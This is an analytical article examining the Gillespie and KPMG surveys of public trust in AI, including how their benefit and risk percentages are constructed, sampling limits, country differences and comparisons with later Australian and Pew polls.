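# Perceived benefits of AI and public ambivalence in the Gillespie and KPMG trust surveys

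## The surveys and how they ask about benefits and risks

Since 2020, a group of Australian university researchers led by Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management, has surveyed the public about artificial intelligence in partnership with KPMG, an international network of accounting and consulting firms. The surveys deal mainly with trust, meaning whether people are willing to rely on AI systems and why. They also cover what people hope to gain from AI, what worries them about it, and whether they think the benefits outweigh the risks. The largest survey in the series, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries.

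In that survey, 83 percent of respondents expected benefits from AI and 79 percent were concerned about its risks. Among people with experience of the kind of AI they were asked about, 73 percent reported benefits and 43 percent reported harms. Overall, 42 percent of respondents said the benefits outweighed the risks, 32 percent said the risks outweighed the benefits, and 26 percent said the two were balanced.

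### From one country to 47

In the first survey, Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020) of the University of Queensland questioned 2,575 Australians in June and July 2020. Their report, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, has a chapter on the challenges AI poses but none on its benefits. The team surveyed five countries in 2021 and 17 in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the 17-country survey, published in 2023, the team was also asking about benefits.

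Gillespie has since moved to the University of Melbourne, where she holds a Chair in Trust. Her team there collected the 47-country data between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 and posted the report on 29 April 2025. Each wave used a new sample, so the surveys can track how views change across a population but not within individuals.

No newer wave seems to have appeared by December 2026. The university's website still presented the 2025 study in mid-2026, and *Conditional Values* (2026), an October paper on attitudes to AI, cites the 2025 report, though neither fact rules out a newer survey. The 47-country data don't seem to have been published in a journal article either, so the main source for the 2025 figures is still the report that the university and KPMG issued together. The nearest academic publication is a book chapter on the previous wave by Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *Trust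 in AI*. They analysed the answers of 17,193 people in the 17 countries and also found that most people expected benefits while sharing concerns about risk.

### Who pays, and what KPMG sells

KPMG has paid for much of this work. The 2025 survey drew on a research partnership between the University of Melbourne and KPMG Australia, which supports Gillespie's chair, and on further money from KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university. Gillespie was already KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust at the time of the first survey, according to Dynamic Business' *Australians have little trust in Artificial intelligence, new study shows*. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, lists an Australian Government grant for the 17-country survey as well as the grant attached to the KPMG chair.

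Gillespie and Steve Lockey led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting. An advisory group gave feedback at various stages, but the researchers say they maintained "independence over the conduct and reporting of the research". At least three of the group's 18 members held senior posts at KPMG, including David Rowlands, its global head of AI. KPMG also published a companion volume, *The age of Intelligence* (2025), in which one chapter pairs survey highlights with "KPMG insights", so a claim attributed to "the KPMG survey" may come from either the research report or this volume.

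KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises clients on AI. In Melbourne Business School's press release for the launch, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), Rowlands described the firm's "Trusted AI" approach as a way "to make trust not only tangible but measurable for clients". The survey found that four in five people would trust an AI system more readily if assurance mechanisms were in place, including independent third-party assurance. A firm that sells such services benefits when people find AI useful but are nervous about it. This is a reason to examine the survey's wording closely, though it is not evidence that anyone distorted the results. The team has published its question wording and cut-offs in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

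### The 2025 sample

The team chose countries to cover the world's regions, include leaders in AI activity and readiness, and span a range of scores on an index of responsible AI governance. The International Monetary Fund classifies 30 of the 47 as advanced economies and 17 as emerging ones. Dynata, a survey panel company, supplied between 1,001 and 1,098 adults in each country, who answered online. The team aimed to match each sample to official statistics on age, gender and region within five percent, but missed that target in some countries. The samples in emerging economies over-represent university-educated people.

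Because the country samples are equal in size, Estonia counts for as much as India in every "global" percentage. In the 17 emerging economies, 57 percent of respondents are willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in the 30 advanced ones. Weighting these figures by the number of countries in each group gives the published overall figure of 46 percent. The survey's global figures therefore describe the average surveyed country rather than the world's population, most of which lives in a few very large countries.

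Professional translators translated the English questionnaire into each country's main language or languages, and separate translators translated it back to check that the questions kept their meaning. The team excluded respondents who finished implausibly fast, failed two attention checks, or failed one attention check and showed another sign of carelessness, such as ticking the same answer throughout. With so many respondents, almost any difference between countries will be statistically significant, so Gillespie and colleagues generally report a difference only if country or economic group accounts for at least three percent of the variation in answers.

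### Four kinds of AI

"AI" did not mean the same thing to everyone who took the survey. All respondents first read a general definition, adapted from that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and some everyday examples. The survey software then assigned each of them at random to one of four use cases, and the questions on trust, benefits, risks and regulation all referred to that one:

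- AI systems in general
- generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts
- healthcare AI, which doctors use to inform diagnosis and treatment
- human resources AI, which managers use to inform hiring and promotion

Random assignment makes the four groups alike in everything but the use case, so differences between their answers reflect the kind of AI rather than differences between the people. However, most headline figures pool all four groups, so about a quarter of the people behind a pooled percentage for "AI" were thinking of software that ranks job applicants. Within a single country, only about 250 people judged each use case. A true random sample of 250 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, compared with three for a sample of 1,000, but the surveys used online panels, which are not random samples.

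Respondents also read a short description of their use case before they rated it. These descriptions explain what the systems are for and how they work, but none mentions how they can go wrong. The healthcare description begins with a system "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", so respondents read that AI improves diagnosis just before they say whether they expect better outcomes from it. The effect may well be small, but any effect would raise expectations.

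### The questions

Respondents saw one list of twelve possible benefits, including improved efficiency, less time on repetitive tasks, lower costs, better decisions, more creativity and greater fairness. They read the words "I expect the use of AI", with their use case filled in, "will result in these potential positive outcomes", and rated each benefit "not at all", "to a small extent", "to a moderate extent", "to a large extent" or "to a very large extent".

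The 13 risks used the same five answers, but the question was "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes of AI". The items include cybersecurity, job loss, misinformation, bias and environmental damage. Expectation and concern are not two ends of one scale, because a person can be very concerned about a serious system failure they think quite unlikely, whereas nobody strongly expects a benefit they think unlikely. So it makes little sense to subtract the 79 percent from the 83 percent to get a net score.

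Respondents were also asked, yes or no, whether they had personally experienced or observed each outcome on the two lists. Only people who reported some experience with their assigned use case, a minority of the sample, got these questions. "Observed" is also a loose term, since it can cover a colleague's lost job or a deepfake seen online as well as something that happened to the respondent.

Respondents then answered a single question comparing benefits and risks: "For you personally, how do the benefits of AI … compare to the risks?" The seven possible answers were three favoring benefits (slightly outweigh, outweigh, strongly outweigh), three favoring risks, and a balanced midpoint. The phrase "for you personally" matters because many of the listed risks, such as misinformation, are harms to society at large.

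The team built its lists of benefits and risks partly from answers to open-ended questions in two large pilot surveys, one of 751 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia and the other of 793 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. This is better than using a list that researchers invent themselves. But everyone in the pilots lived in one of three rich English-speaking countries, so the lists may omit benefits that people in Nigeria or Egypt hope for. A fixed list can also put ideas in respondents' minds. Someone who rates "increased fairness" as a moderate expectation may never have connected AI with fairness before reading the survey.

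The surveys measure trust and acceptance separately. Gillespie and colleagues define trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system", for instance by relying on its output or giving it personal data, based on positive expectations about how it will work. They measure it with seven items, each on a scale from completely unwilling to completely willing. To measure acceptance, they ask how far respondents accept or approve of the use of AI, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". People can accept AI without approving of it. In the 2020 survey, where accepting and approving were separate answers, Lockey and colleagues found that 42 percent of Australians accepted AI and only 16 percent approved of it.

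### How answers become percentages

Most of the published percentages depend on a decision about where to cut the scale.

| Measure | Points on the scale | Answers that count towards the headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | 5 | "To a moderate extent" and above |
| Concern about risks | 5 | "To a moderate extent" and above |
| Experience of a benefit or harm | Yes or no | Yes |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 7 | "Slightly outweigh" and above; the midpoint does not count |
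| Trust | 7 | "Somewhat willing" and above; the midpoint does not count |
| Acceptance | 5 | "Moderately" and above |

The report labels the answer "to a moderate extent" as "moderate to high". A respondent with no strong feelings about AI who gives that answer for all 25 benefits and risks therefore counts among both those who expect benefits and those who are concerned about risks. If they also choose the midpoint of the benefit-risk question, they join the 26 percent who see a balance. A respondent who expects enormous benefits and is extremely worried could be counted the same way in all three figures.

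The charts of benefits and risks combine moderate and high answers, so they don't show how many respondents gave only a moderate one. The average scores by country give some idea. On the five-point scale, where 3 means "to a moderate extent", Americans average 3.1 for expected benefits and 3.4 for concern about risks. Australians average 2.9 and 3.5. Nigerians are enthusiastic, averaging 4.1 for benefits. In much of the rich world, though, the average answer on benefits is close to the middle of the scale, even when most people are counted as expecting them.

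The published breakdown for acceptance shows how much the total depends on counting the midpoint. Of the 72 percent who accept AI, 39 points are people who accept it "moderately" and 33 are people who accept it "highly" or "completely". Trust is measured more strictly, because only answers above the midpoint count. This difference explains a good deal of the gap between the 46 percent who trust AI and the 72 percent who accept it, which features prominently in the report. If the 19 percent who were neither willing nor unwilling to trust AI were also counted, trust would be 65 percent. If only high or complete acceptance were counted, acceptance would be 33 percent, below trust. The two midpoints are not equivalent, since "moderately" expresses mild acceptance rather than neutrality, but the gap is much less robust than the two percentages suggest.

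The overall figures for benefits and harms are also easy to misread. Each of the four matches the plain average of the percentages on its own list, not the share of people who chose at least one item. The 83 percent for expected benefits equals the average of 12 percentages that range from 74 to 89, so at least 89 percent of respondents must expect some benefit. The gap is wider for harms. Gillespie and colleagues write that two in five people have experienced or observed negative outcomes, based on an average of 43 percent, but 55 percent of those who were asked reported a loss of human interaction, so more than half had experienced or observed at least one harm. In its launch release, Melbourne Business School wrote that "four in five" people experience benefits, which is higher than the report's overall figure of 73 percent.

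## The benefits people expect and the benefits they report

People most often expect AI to reduce the time spent on repetitive tasks. Gillespie and colleagues count an expectation if it is at least moderate, and by that measure 89 percent of respondents in the 2025 survey expected this benefit. Almost as many expected better efficiency. Increased fairness, for instance through less human bias, came last of the 12 benefits listed, although 74 percent still expected it.

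| Benefit | Expect it (% of respondents) | Have experienced or observed it (% of those asked) |
|---|---|---|
| Less time on mundane or repetitive tasks | 89 | 81 |
| Improved efficiency | 88 | 82 |
| Improved accessibility | 86 | 78 |
| Improved effectiveness | 85 | 78 |
| Enhanced precision or personalisation | 84 | 72 |
| Reduced costs or better use of resources | 84 | 68 |
| Innovation | 83 | 72 |
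| Enhancing what people can do | 82 | 74 |
| Enhanced decision-making and problem-solving | 82 | 71 |
| Improved outcomes for people | 81 | 73 |
| Enhanced creativity | 75 | 69 |
| Increased fairness | 74 | 54 |

Several items near the top of the table overlap. Someone who believes that AI gets work done faster could reasonably tick four of the 12 items: less repetitive work, efficiency, effectiveness and lower costs. The list therefore gives a good deal of weight to productivity. Expectations are lower only for creativity and fairness, and even for these, three quarters of respondents have at least a moderate expectation.

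These expectations barely moved between late 2022 and late 2024, even though the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 percent. Across the 17 countries that the team surveyed both times, expected benefits stayed the same in most and rose or fell slightly in five. That comparison leaves out generative AI, which the team asked about only in 2024.

### What 83 and 73 percent measure

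The two headline figures are averages of the percentages in the table. The 12 percentages for expected benefits add up to 993, which gives an average of 82.75, or 83 when rounded. The 12 for experienced benefits add up to 872, which gives an average of 72.67, or 73.

The typical respondent expects about 10 of the 12 benefits, and the typical person asked about experience reports nearly nine. The share of people who reported at least one benefit is higher than the average share for each benefit. It is at least 82 percent of those asked about experience, because that many reported better efficiency.

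The table also shows that at most 74 percent of respondents expect all 12 benefits, and at most 54 percent of those asked have experienced all 12. The published figures do not show how many people fall between none and all 12. An average of nearly nine benefits could mean that almost everyone reports eight or nine, or that about half report all 12 and the rest report about five.

### Who answered the questions about experience

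The larger problem is that the 73 percent covers only people with experience of the kind of AI they were assigned. That was 59 percent of the group assigned to AI in general, 50 percent for generative AI, 21 percent for human resources AI and 18 percent for healthcare AI.

The four groups were about equal in size, so the share of the whole sample that got these questions is roughly the average of those four numbers:

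(59 + 50 + 21 + 18) ÷ 4 = 37 percent

If 73 percent of that 37 percent reported benefits, they make up about 27 percent of all respondents, or some 13,000 of the 48,340. Gillespie and colleagues don't give this figure, which is an estimate from the published shares. Like the 73 percent, it is an average across the 12 benefits. By the same method, at least 30 percent of all respondents must have reported at least one benefit.

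The true share of people who feel they have benefited from AI is probably well above 27 percent, but the survey does not measure it. Two thirds of respondents say they intentionally use AI at least every few months, and many of them were never asked the questions about benefits they had experienced. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day but was assigned healthcare AI, and had no experience with it, would have skipped those questions.

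The restriction also makes it hard to read the gap between the two columns as disappointment. For example, 84 percent expected AI to cut costs and 68 percent reported that it did. The 84 percent is based on all respondents, with the four kinds of AI weighted equally, while the 68 percent is based on a group in which about three quarters were judging generative AI or AI in general. The questions also differed, since an expectation had to be at least moderate to count, but a single observed instance was enough for a "yes" on experience.

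Reports of some benefits differ greatly by kind of AI. Among people with experience of human resources or healthcare AI, 62 to 64 percent reported increased fairness, compared with 41 to 42 percent for generative AI or AI in general. The gap was smaller for lower costs, at 68 to 74 percent compared with 59 to 60 percent. The fairness figures are hard to reconcile with the 54 percent in the table, because weighting them by the number of people who answered about each kind of AI gives about 47 percent overall. The team may have calculated the two sets of results differently.

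Gillespie and colleagues explain the restriction in an endnote, but their main text says that 73 percent of people are "personally experiencing or observing these benefits". Some of the publicity omits the restriction entirely, including the team's own web summary, Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which has "three in four (73%)" reporting benefits, and the school's launch release, which says "four in five people".

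UNLEASH's *66% of individuals may be using AI, but 79% are wary* (2025), an article on a human resources news site, repeats the 73 percent figure without its qualifier, saying only that "respondents" reported experiencing the benefits. It also illustrates the public's 83 percent with figures, such as 67 percent for efficiency, that come from separate questions only employees answered.

### Benefits at work

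Those employee questions are in one respect a better test than the general list, because they let people say that AI had made things worse. The survey asked how AI tools had affected 14 aspects of work, with answers from "greatly reduced" to "greatly increased". Some of the results were:

| Aspect of work | Reduced (%) | No impact (%) | Increased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 9 | 24 | 67 |
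| Idea generation and innovation | 12 | 29 | 59 |
| Quality or accuracy of work and decisions | 10 | 32 | 58 |
| Revenue-generating activity | 10 | 44 | 46 |
| Time on repetitive or mundane tasks | 36 | 25 | 39 |
| Workload | 40 | 34 | 26 |
| Stress and pressure | 36 | 38 | 26 |

Only employees whose organisations use AI answered this question, and 77 percent of employees said theirs did. The 67 percent who reported at least a slight rise in efficiency are therefore about 52 percent of all employees, and the 46 percent who reported at least a slight rise in revenue-generating activity are about 35 percent. The question was about AI in the workplace rather than the respondent's own use of it, so some people were judging tools that only their colleagues used.

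Employees are much better placed to judge whether their own work has become less tedious than whether AI has brought in revenue, which most of them would have to infer. Among managers, 59 percent reported an increase in revenue-generating activity, compared with 40 to 43 percent in other occupations. Managers may see more of the accounts, but they may also have chosen the tools, which could bias their answers. The revenue result is better evidence of how employees think AI is going at their organisation than of its effect on income.

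The survey's answers on repetitive work seem to conflict. In the general list of benefits, less time on repetitive tasks is the most widely expected, and 81 percent of those asked had experienced or observed it. But at work, slightly more people say that AI has increased the time spent on such tasks (39 percent) than say it has reduced it (36 percent). KPMG's release on the American results also lists more time on repetitive tasks among the "unexpected downsides" that US workers reported.

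The wording of the questions must be part of the explanation. In the general list, less repetitive work is presented as a positive outcome, and respondents say whether they have ever experienced or observed it. An employee whose software now drafts routine emails can truthfully say yes, even if checking the drafts takes longer than writing them did. The workplace question is about the overall direction of change, so that employee would have to answer that repetitive work had increased. The two groups of respondents also differ, since one has experience of a particular kind of AI and the other works in organisations that use any AI.

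Some employees may also have misread the scale. For efficiency, innovation and quality, "increased" is the favorable answer, and people answering quickly could have kept choosing it when they meant "improved". This can't explain the whole result, because the same mistake would have affected the workload item, and only 26 percent said their workload had increased. Gillespie and colleagues take the answers at face value and point to earlier research in which new technology made work more intense. Whichever explanation is right, the workplace result is a reason not to treat the 81 percent as evidence that AI has, on balance, relieved people of repetitive work.

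### Who reports the most benefits

People with higher incomes or some training in AI expect and report more benefits. Respondents placed their household on a ten-step income scale, which the team divided into low, middle and high. Training could mean a university course, training at work or informal learning.

| Group | Expect benefits (%) | Report benefits (% of those asked) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 90 | 80 |
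| Middle income | 83 | 72 |
| Low income | 74 | 60 |
| AI training | 89 | 79 |
| No AI training | 79 | 63 |

The differences are wider for some individual benefits. Among people with training, 75 percent report lower costs or better use of resources and 76 percent report more creativity, compared with 53 and 54 percent of those without. In the high-income group, 80 percent report better decision-making, compared with 59 percent in the low-income group. At work, 76 percent of trained employees say efficiency has increased, compared with 56 percent of untrained employees.

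Gillespie and colleagues found that concern about negative outcomes, and experience of them, was much the same in every group. This is evidence against the idea that trained and affluent people report more benefits simply because they are more inclined to agree with survey questions. If that were the reason, they should have reported more harms too.

The link between training and reported benefits doesn't show that training produces them. Among people with high incomes, 70 percent have had some AI training, compared with 18 percent of those with low incomes. People who find AI useful may also be more likely to seek training or have employers who pay for it. And training is more common in emerging economies, where people report more benefits anyway, so a global comparison of trained and untrained people partly reflects differences between countries.

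People's confidence that they can use AI effectively is more strongly correlated with expecting and experiencing benefits than training is. The correlation is between 0.38 and 0.45 for confidence and 0.25 for training, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skilled users may get more out of AI, but people who are confident in their skills may also be quicker to credit AI with a success.

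The headline figure of 73 percent comes from people who were considerably better prepared to use AI than the public as a whole. If 79 percent of trained people and 63 percent of untrained people report benefits, an overall figure of 73 percent requires roughly six in ten of those asked to have had training, compared with 39 percent of the full sample.

### Reported gains and measured gains

All of these results record what people believe AI has done for them, and other answers in the survey give some reason to doubt how well they can judge. In organisations that use AI, 58 percent of employees say it has improved the quality or accuracy of work. But 66 percent of employees who use AI say they have relied on its output without evaluating it, which makes it hard to judge whether that output was accurate, and 56 percent say they have made mistakes because of it. These last two figures include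 people who say it happens only rarely.

More recent surveys have the same problem. *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (Australian National University, 2026) reports that most users say the technology improves how they do their jobs or study. The finding comes from *AI Adoption in Australia*, a report by Herrington, Biddle and colleagues, which was produced in partnership with Google and draws on a nationally representative survey from late 2025. Since the finding covers only users, who are almost half of the adult population, "most users" could mean anything from about a quarter of Australian adults to nearly half. In the 2025 KPMG survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that 55 percent of Australian respondents reported experiencing benefits from AI, well below the global figure.

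To find out whether a reported gain is real, researchers need to compare work done with AI to similar work done without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in a 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

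The trial took place within months of the 47-country survey, so the tools were of the same generation. It covered only 16 people doing one demanding kind of work, and we can't infer from it how many of the employees who reported better efficiency were mistaken. But it shows that people can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, even when they have just finished the work and know it well.

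AI tools have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, METR reported that newer tools were probably speeding developers up, but said its estimates were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

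## Whether the benefits outweigh the risks

Overall, 42 percent of respondents said the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 32 percent said the risks outweigh the benefits, and 26 percent saw a balance. Half of respondents in emerging economies chose benefits, compared with 38 percent in advanced economies, where almost as many (37 percent) chose risks.

The range across countries is much wider. In Nigeria, 74 percent chose benefits, compared with 30 percent in Australia, where 46 percent chose risks. The table compares nine countries. Its two averages use the survey's five-point scales, and its last column gives the share of the sample with a university degree.

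| Country | Benefits outweigh risks (%) | Average expected benefits | Average concern about risks | Have a degree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 74 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 78 |
| China | 69 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 76 |
| India | 55 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 87 |
| South Korea | 49 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 73 |
| Brazil | 44 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 48 |
| Japan | 41 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 57 |
| Colombia | 39 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 44 |
| United States | 35 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 56 |
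| Australia | 30 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 44 |

Gillespie and colleagues report that in no country did as many as half of respondents say the risks outweigh the benefits. They take this to suggest that "most people in all countries acknowledge the benefits of AI systems". That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the finding, because people can see large benefits and still think the risks are greater, or call the two balanced while expecting little of either. The same reasoning would imply that most people in 39 of the 47 countries acknowledge the risks, since a majority said the benefits outweigh the risks in only eight. The list of expected benefits is better evidence for the claim, since even in Australia 65 percent expect benefits from AI.

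The lack of a majority also depends on counting people who chose the midpoint. About 24 percent of Australians chose "balanced", and 61 percent of the rest chose risks. The average answer on the seven-point scale likewise falls on the risk side of the midpoint in 16 countries, all advanced economies.

### Why emerging economies are more positive

Nigeria, China, Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates account for much of the gap between emerging and advanced economies. They are the most favorable of the 47 countries, and Gillespie and colleagues also single them out for high trust and use. In the other 11 emerging economies, an average of 44 percent say the benefits outweigh the risks, only six points above the figure for advanced economies.

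People in emerging and advanced economies are about equally concerned about the risks of AI (78 and 79 percent). The average level of concern is about 3.45 in both groups, so the similarity doesn't depend on the cutoff used to count people as concerned. People in emerging economies are slightly more likely to report having experienced or observed harms (46 percent compared with 40), and 12 points more likely to report job losses. The difference between the groups is in their view of the benefits. In emerging economies 90 percent expect benefits, compared with 79 percent in advanced economies. Among the minority who answered the questions about experience, 82 percent in emerging economies and 65 percent in advanced economies reported benefits.

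Within the emerging economies, however, whether people think the benefits outweigh the risks depends heavily on how worried they are. Colombians expect slightly more from AI than Chinese respondents do but are far more worried about the risks, and only 39 percent of them say the benefits are greater, compared with 69 percent in China. As in Colombia, expectations and concern are high in Argentina, Chile and Mexico, and the share who say the benefits are greater is close to the global average.

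Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may be more useful in emerging economies because it fills gaps in services. A diagnostic system, for instance, could make more difference where doctors are scarce than where they are plentiful. They also mention the growing role of new technology in these countries' economic development. Both ideas are plausible, but the survey results only partly support the first. If AI were mainly filling gaps in services, we might expect reported benefits to differ most in access to services and in outcomes. Outcomes for people do show one of the three largest differences (84 percent compared with 64), but the other two are in fairness (66 and 43) and creativity (80 and 59), which have less to do with scarce services.

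Greater familiarity is another possible reason. In emerging economies, 80 percent of people use AI regularly, compared with 58 percent in advanced ones, and half have had some training, compared with about a third. But as with the link between training and reported benefits, these figures don't show whether familiarity or a favorable view of AI came first.

The groups may also use rating scales differently, and the survey can't rule this out. If people in some countries tend to choose higher answers whatever the question, their answers will overstate both what they expect from AI and how concerned they are about it. The groups' actual levels of concern could then differ even though the reported figures are nearly identical.

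### Who is missing from the samples

The samples are a more serious problem. Online panels in emerging economies tend to attract people who are better educated, younger, richer and more urban than the general population. The six countries most favorable to AI also have the highest shares of graduates in their samples, from 74 percent in Saudi Arabia to 87 percent in India. The team also struggled to reach people over 65 in China and Egypt, and the samples from China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than those countries' populations.

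Gillespie and colleagues compared countries and economic groups again after adjusting statistically for age and education. The differences they report remained, so they conclude that age and education alone don't explain them.

This check is useful, but it can't make up for people who never entered the sample. In India, only about 130 of the roughly 1,000 respondents had no degree. The adjustment uses their answers to represent the great majority of Indian adults, but they are unusual because they have internet access and have signed up to answer surveys. The check as described also leaves out income and urban residence. Within the survey, people with high incomes expect more benefits but are no less concerned about risks, and emerging economies differ from advanced ones in the same way. Some of the gap could therefore come from the absence of poorer and rural respondents, but it isn't possible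 to tell how much from these data.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that only 19 percent of people in India were more concerned, so the optimism of Indian respondents is not peculiar to the KPMG survey. But the lowest figure, 16 percent, came from South Korea, an advanced economy. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* shows that Brazil, an emerging economy, was near the high end, with roughly half of adults more concerned than excited. Whether a country's economy is advanced or emerging is therefore at best a rough guide to how its people feel about AI.

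### The fall between 2022 and 2024

Seventeen countries have comparable data from late 2022 and the 2025 report. Across these countries, the share of respondents saying the benefits outweigh the risks fell from 50 to 41 percent. The average answer fell in every country except Estonia and South Korea. No country's average was on the risk side of the midpoint in 2022, but two years later eight countries' averages were: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

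The share of people who said the benefits outweigh the risks fell most in Brazil, from 71 to 44 percent, and India, from 72 to 55 percent. The average answer in each country dropped by only about half a point on the seven-point scale and stayed on the benefit side. The share counts "slightly outweigh" and "strongly outweigh" equally, so it can fall a long way when people who were mildly positive move to the midpoint.

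The 41 percent figure covers 17 countries, 13 of them advanced economies, and excludes generative AI. The overall figure of 42 percent covers all 47 countries and all four use cases, so the similarity between the two is coincidental. It would be wrong to say that the global figure fell from 50 to 42 percent, because there is no 2022 figure for the other 30 countries.

Each wave used a new sample, so the results don't show how many people changed their minds. The nine-point fall could mean that nine in every hundred people moved away from "benefits outweigh" and nobody moved towards it, or that 20 moved away and 11 moved towards it. Differences in who joined the panels could also explain some of the change, though this is a greater worry for a single country than for the overall trend, which appears almost everywhere.

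People became more negative even though their expectations of benefits held steady. Concern about the listed risks rose in nine of the 17 countries, with large increases in the Netherlands (67 to 85 percent) and Germany (65 to 79 percent), but the overall average barely moved, from 3.3 to 3.4 on the five-point scale. The biggest change was in general worry about AI. The share of people who felt at least moderately worried rose from 49 to 62 percent overall, and from 49 to 75 percent in Brazil. Excitement fell in 11 countries.

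Worry about AI and judgments of whether its benefits outweigh its risks don't always move together, so changes in worry may not explain changes in those judgments. Estonians became much more worried but judged the balance of benefits and risks just as they had before. In China, worry fell slightly, and so did the average answer on whether benefits outweigh risks.

The country figures give little support to Gillespie and colleagues' suggestion that hype may be giving way to a more realistic view as people use AI and discover its limits. If that were happening, opinion should have fallen most where AI spread fastest. But the share of employees who say their organisation uses AI rose by 44 points in South Korea, one of the largest increases, and South Koreans' view of whether the benefits outweigh the risks did not change. In Brazil and India, where opinion fell most, the share rose by 34 and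 27 points. This is a crude test, because many Indian and Brazilian organisations already used AI in 2022 and use at work is only one kind of exposure.

### What newer polls add

Polls since early 2025 suggest that opinion of AI has continued to worsen in some countries, but pollsters word the question differently, so their figures are easy to misuse. The differences are easiest to see in Australia, where several organisations have asked people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks.

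The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, asks people whether, "on balance", AI's potential benefits outweigh its potential risks "to society" or the risks outweigh the benefits, with no middle option. The institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 52 percent chose risks in 2024 and 64 percent in 2026. The later poll surveyed 2,013 people from 2 to 15 March, according to Property Update (2026). By November the share choosing risks was 65 percent, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026).

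In a separate poll, Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 Australians online from 20 to 28 January 2026 for the Safe AI Campaign, which advocates stronger AI rules. The campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that 46 percent said the risks outweigh the benefits, 33 percent said the benefits outweigh the risks, and 21 percent were unsure.

| Poll of Australians | Date | Benefits and risks for whom | Other option offered | Risks outweigh (%) | Benefits outweigh (%) |
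|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute | 2024 | Society | None | 52 | 45 |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | "You personally" | Balanced | 46 | 30 |
| Safe AI Campaign | August 2025 | Not specified | Unsure | 46 | 35 |
| Safe AI Campaign | January 2026 | Not specified | Unsure | 46 | 33 |
| Lowy Institute | March 2026 | Society | None | 64 | 34 |

The share of Australians choosing risks over benefits was 46 percent in the KPMG survey and 65 percent in Lowy's latest poll two years later. Much of that difference could come from the answers on offer rather than a change in opinion. The January and March 2026 polls were less than two months apart and found almost the same share choosing benefits (33 and 34 percent), but the share choosing risks was 18 points higher in the Lowy poll, which did not offer "unsure" as an answer. People without a firm view may lean towards risks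 when they have to pick a side.

We can't assume that the KPMG survey's middle group would behave in the same way, because "balanced" is a different answer from "unsure". If that group had split evenly, the Australian result would have been 58 percent for risks and 42 percent for benefits, more negative than Lowy's 2024 poll. If only a quarter of the group had chosen risks, the result would have been 52 to 48, close to Lowy's. An exact match is unlikely in any case, because the KPMG figures also include people who were judging AI in hiring or healthcare.

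The difference between "for you personally" and "to society" seems to matter less. The Safe AI Campaign's poll also asked whether AI is positive or negative overall, and in January 2026, 51 percent called it positive for themselves and 48 percent for society. People may have given similar answers because they considered both together, so a fairer test would randomly assign each wording to half the sample. The gap between the two types of question is larger, as about half the sample called AI positive but only a third said its benefits outweigh its risks. The word "risks" may lead people to think about what could go wrong in future, while "positive" may bring to mind their experience so far.

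To find real change, we have to compare answers to the same question over time. Lowy's question shows a rise of 12 points from 2024 to March 2026, far more than sampling error would produce, but the result then hardly moved up to November. HCAMag's *'National tension'* reports that the pollster Roy Morgan found 65 percent of Australians agreed that AI "creates more problems than it solves", up eight points since 2023. The Safe AI Campaign's figures hardly changed between August 2025 and January 2026, but that is a short period. Together with the KPMG results for 2022 and 2024, these polls make it likely that Australians have become more negative about AI, whatever the exact level.

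Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI's spread, more excited than concerned, or equally both, without mentioning benefits or risks. Across countries in 2025, a median of 34 percent were more concerned, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited. People can feel uneasy about AI's spread and still think they gain from it, so a country can rank differently on Pew's question and KPMG's. About half of Italians were more concerned than excited, among the highest shares in Pew's survey, but Italy is close to the average on the KPMG question, with 41 percent saying the benefits outweigh the risks.

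*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mix of concern and excitement about AI in Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs. In the KPMG survey, however, people in emerging economies were more likely to say they had already experienced or observed job losses from AI. Pessimism about employment therefore doesn't seem to come from living where AI has visibly eliminated jobs.

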